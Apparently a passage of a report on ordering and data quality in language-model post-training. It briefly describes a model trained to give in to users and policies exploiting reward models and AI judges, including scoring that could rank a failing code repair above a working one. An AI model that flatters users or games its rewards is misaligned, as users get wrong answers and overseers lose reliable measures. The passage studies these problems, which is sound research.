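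Much of the increase came from automatically labelled pairs, in which a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. After training on these pairs alone, the resulting model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. None of the pairs showed a model giving in to a user, and removing the most suspicious pairs barely lowered the rate. Developers therefore need to test behaviour after each training stage as well as inspect the data.

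Amazon trained Rufus-Air with verified feedback first and a reward model last, without DPO. Chang and colleagues chose this order to limit how long the policy trains on rewards it could exploit. They still put instruction following early, even though it uses an AI judge, because they thought the policy had little room to exploit that judge.

The choice of prompts also affected label quality in the final stage. The team first tried a more varied set of prompts, but the reward model could not score the responses reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. With simpler prompts, the win rate in creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the other monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. In the earlier mixed-reward experiment, training with a reward model after training on mathematics erased the mathematics gains. The Rufus-Air stage may have done less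 damage because it ran for only 29 iterations.

Other recipes skip preference training or repeat stages. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning followed directly by training on verified feedback, with separate runs for the reasoning and ordinary versions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's recipe as a loop: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the policy's best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. These recipes use different models and data, so their results don't show which order is best.

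### When quality and compute are hard to separate

Adding training steps can change label quality, so a developer weighing quality against compute cannot treat quality as fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak AI judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training, the share marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but the list left out important qualities, which better marking could not fix. When judges compared the responses without the list, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts.

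In Ye and Benton's experiments, the cheap judge's agreement with the expert also fell as the policy trained against it, and rewriting the instructions with fresh feedback generally did not restore it to its original level. A developer who spends the whole labelling budget before training will have nothing left to detect or correct such a decline.

The trade-off is also too simple when a task has both checkable and uncheckable parts. Tests can show that a code repair works, for example, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain. If passing the tests earns 1 point and a style judge awards up to 2, adding the scores can rank a stylish repair that fails above a plain one that works.

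Giving style points only to repairs that pass avoids this problem. But if no repair in a group passes, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, so the developer may need easier tasks or more responses per task.
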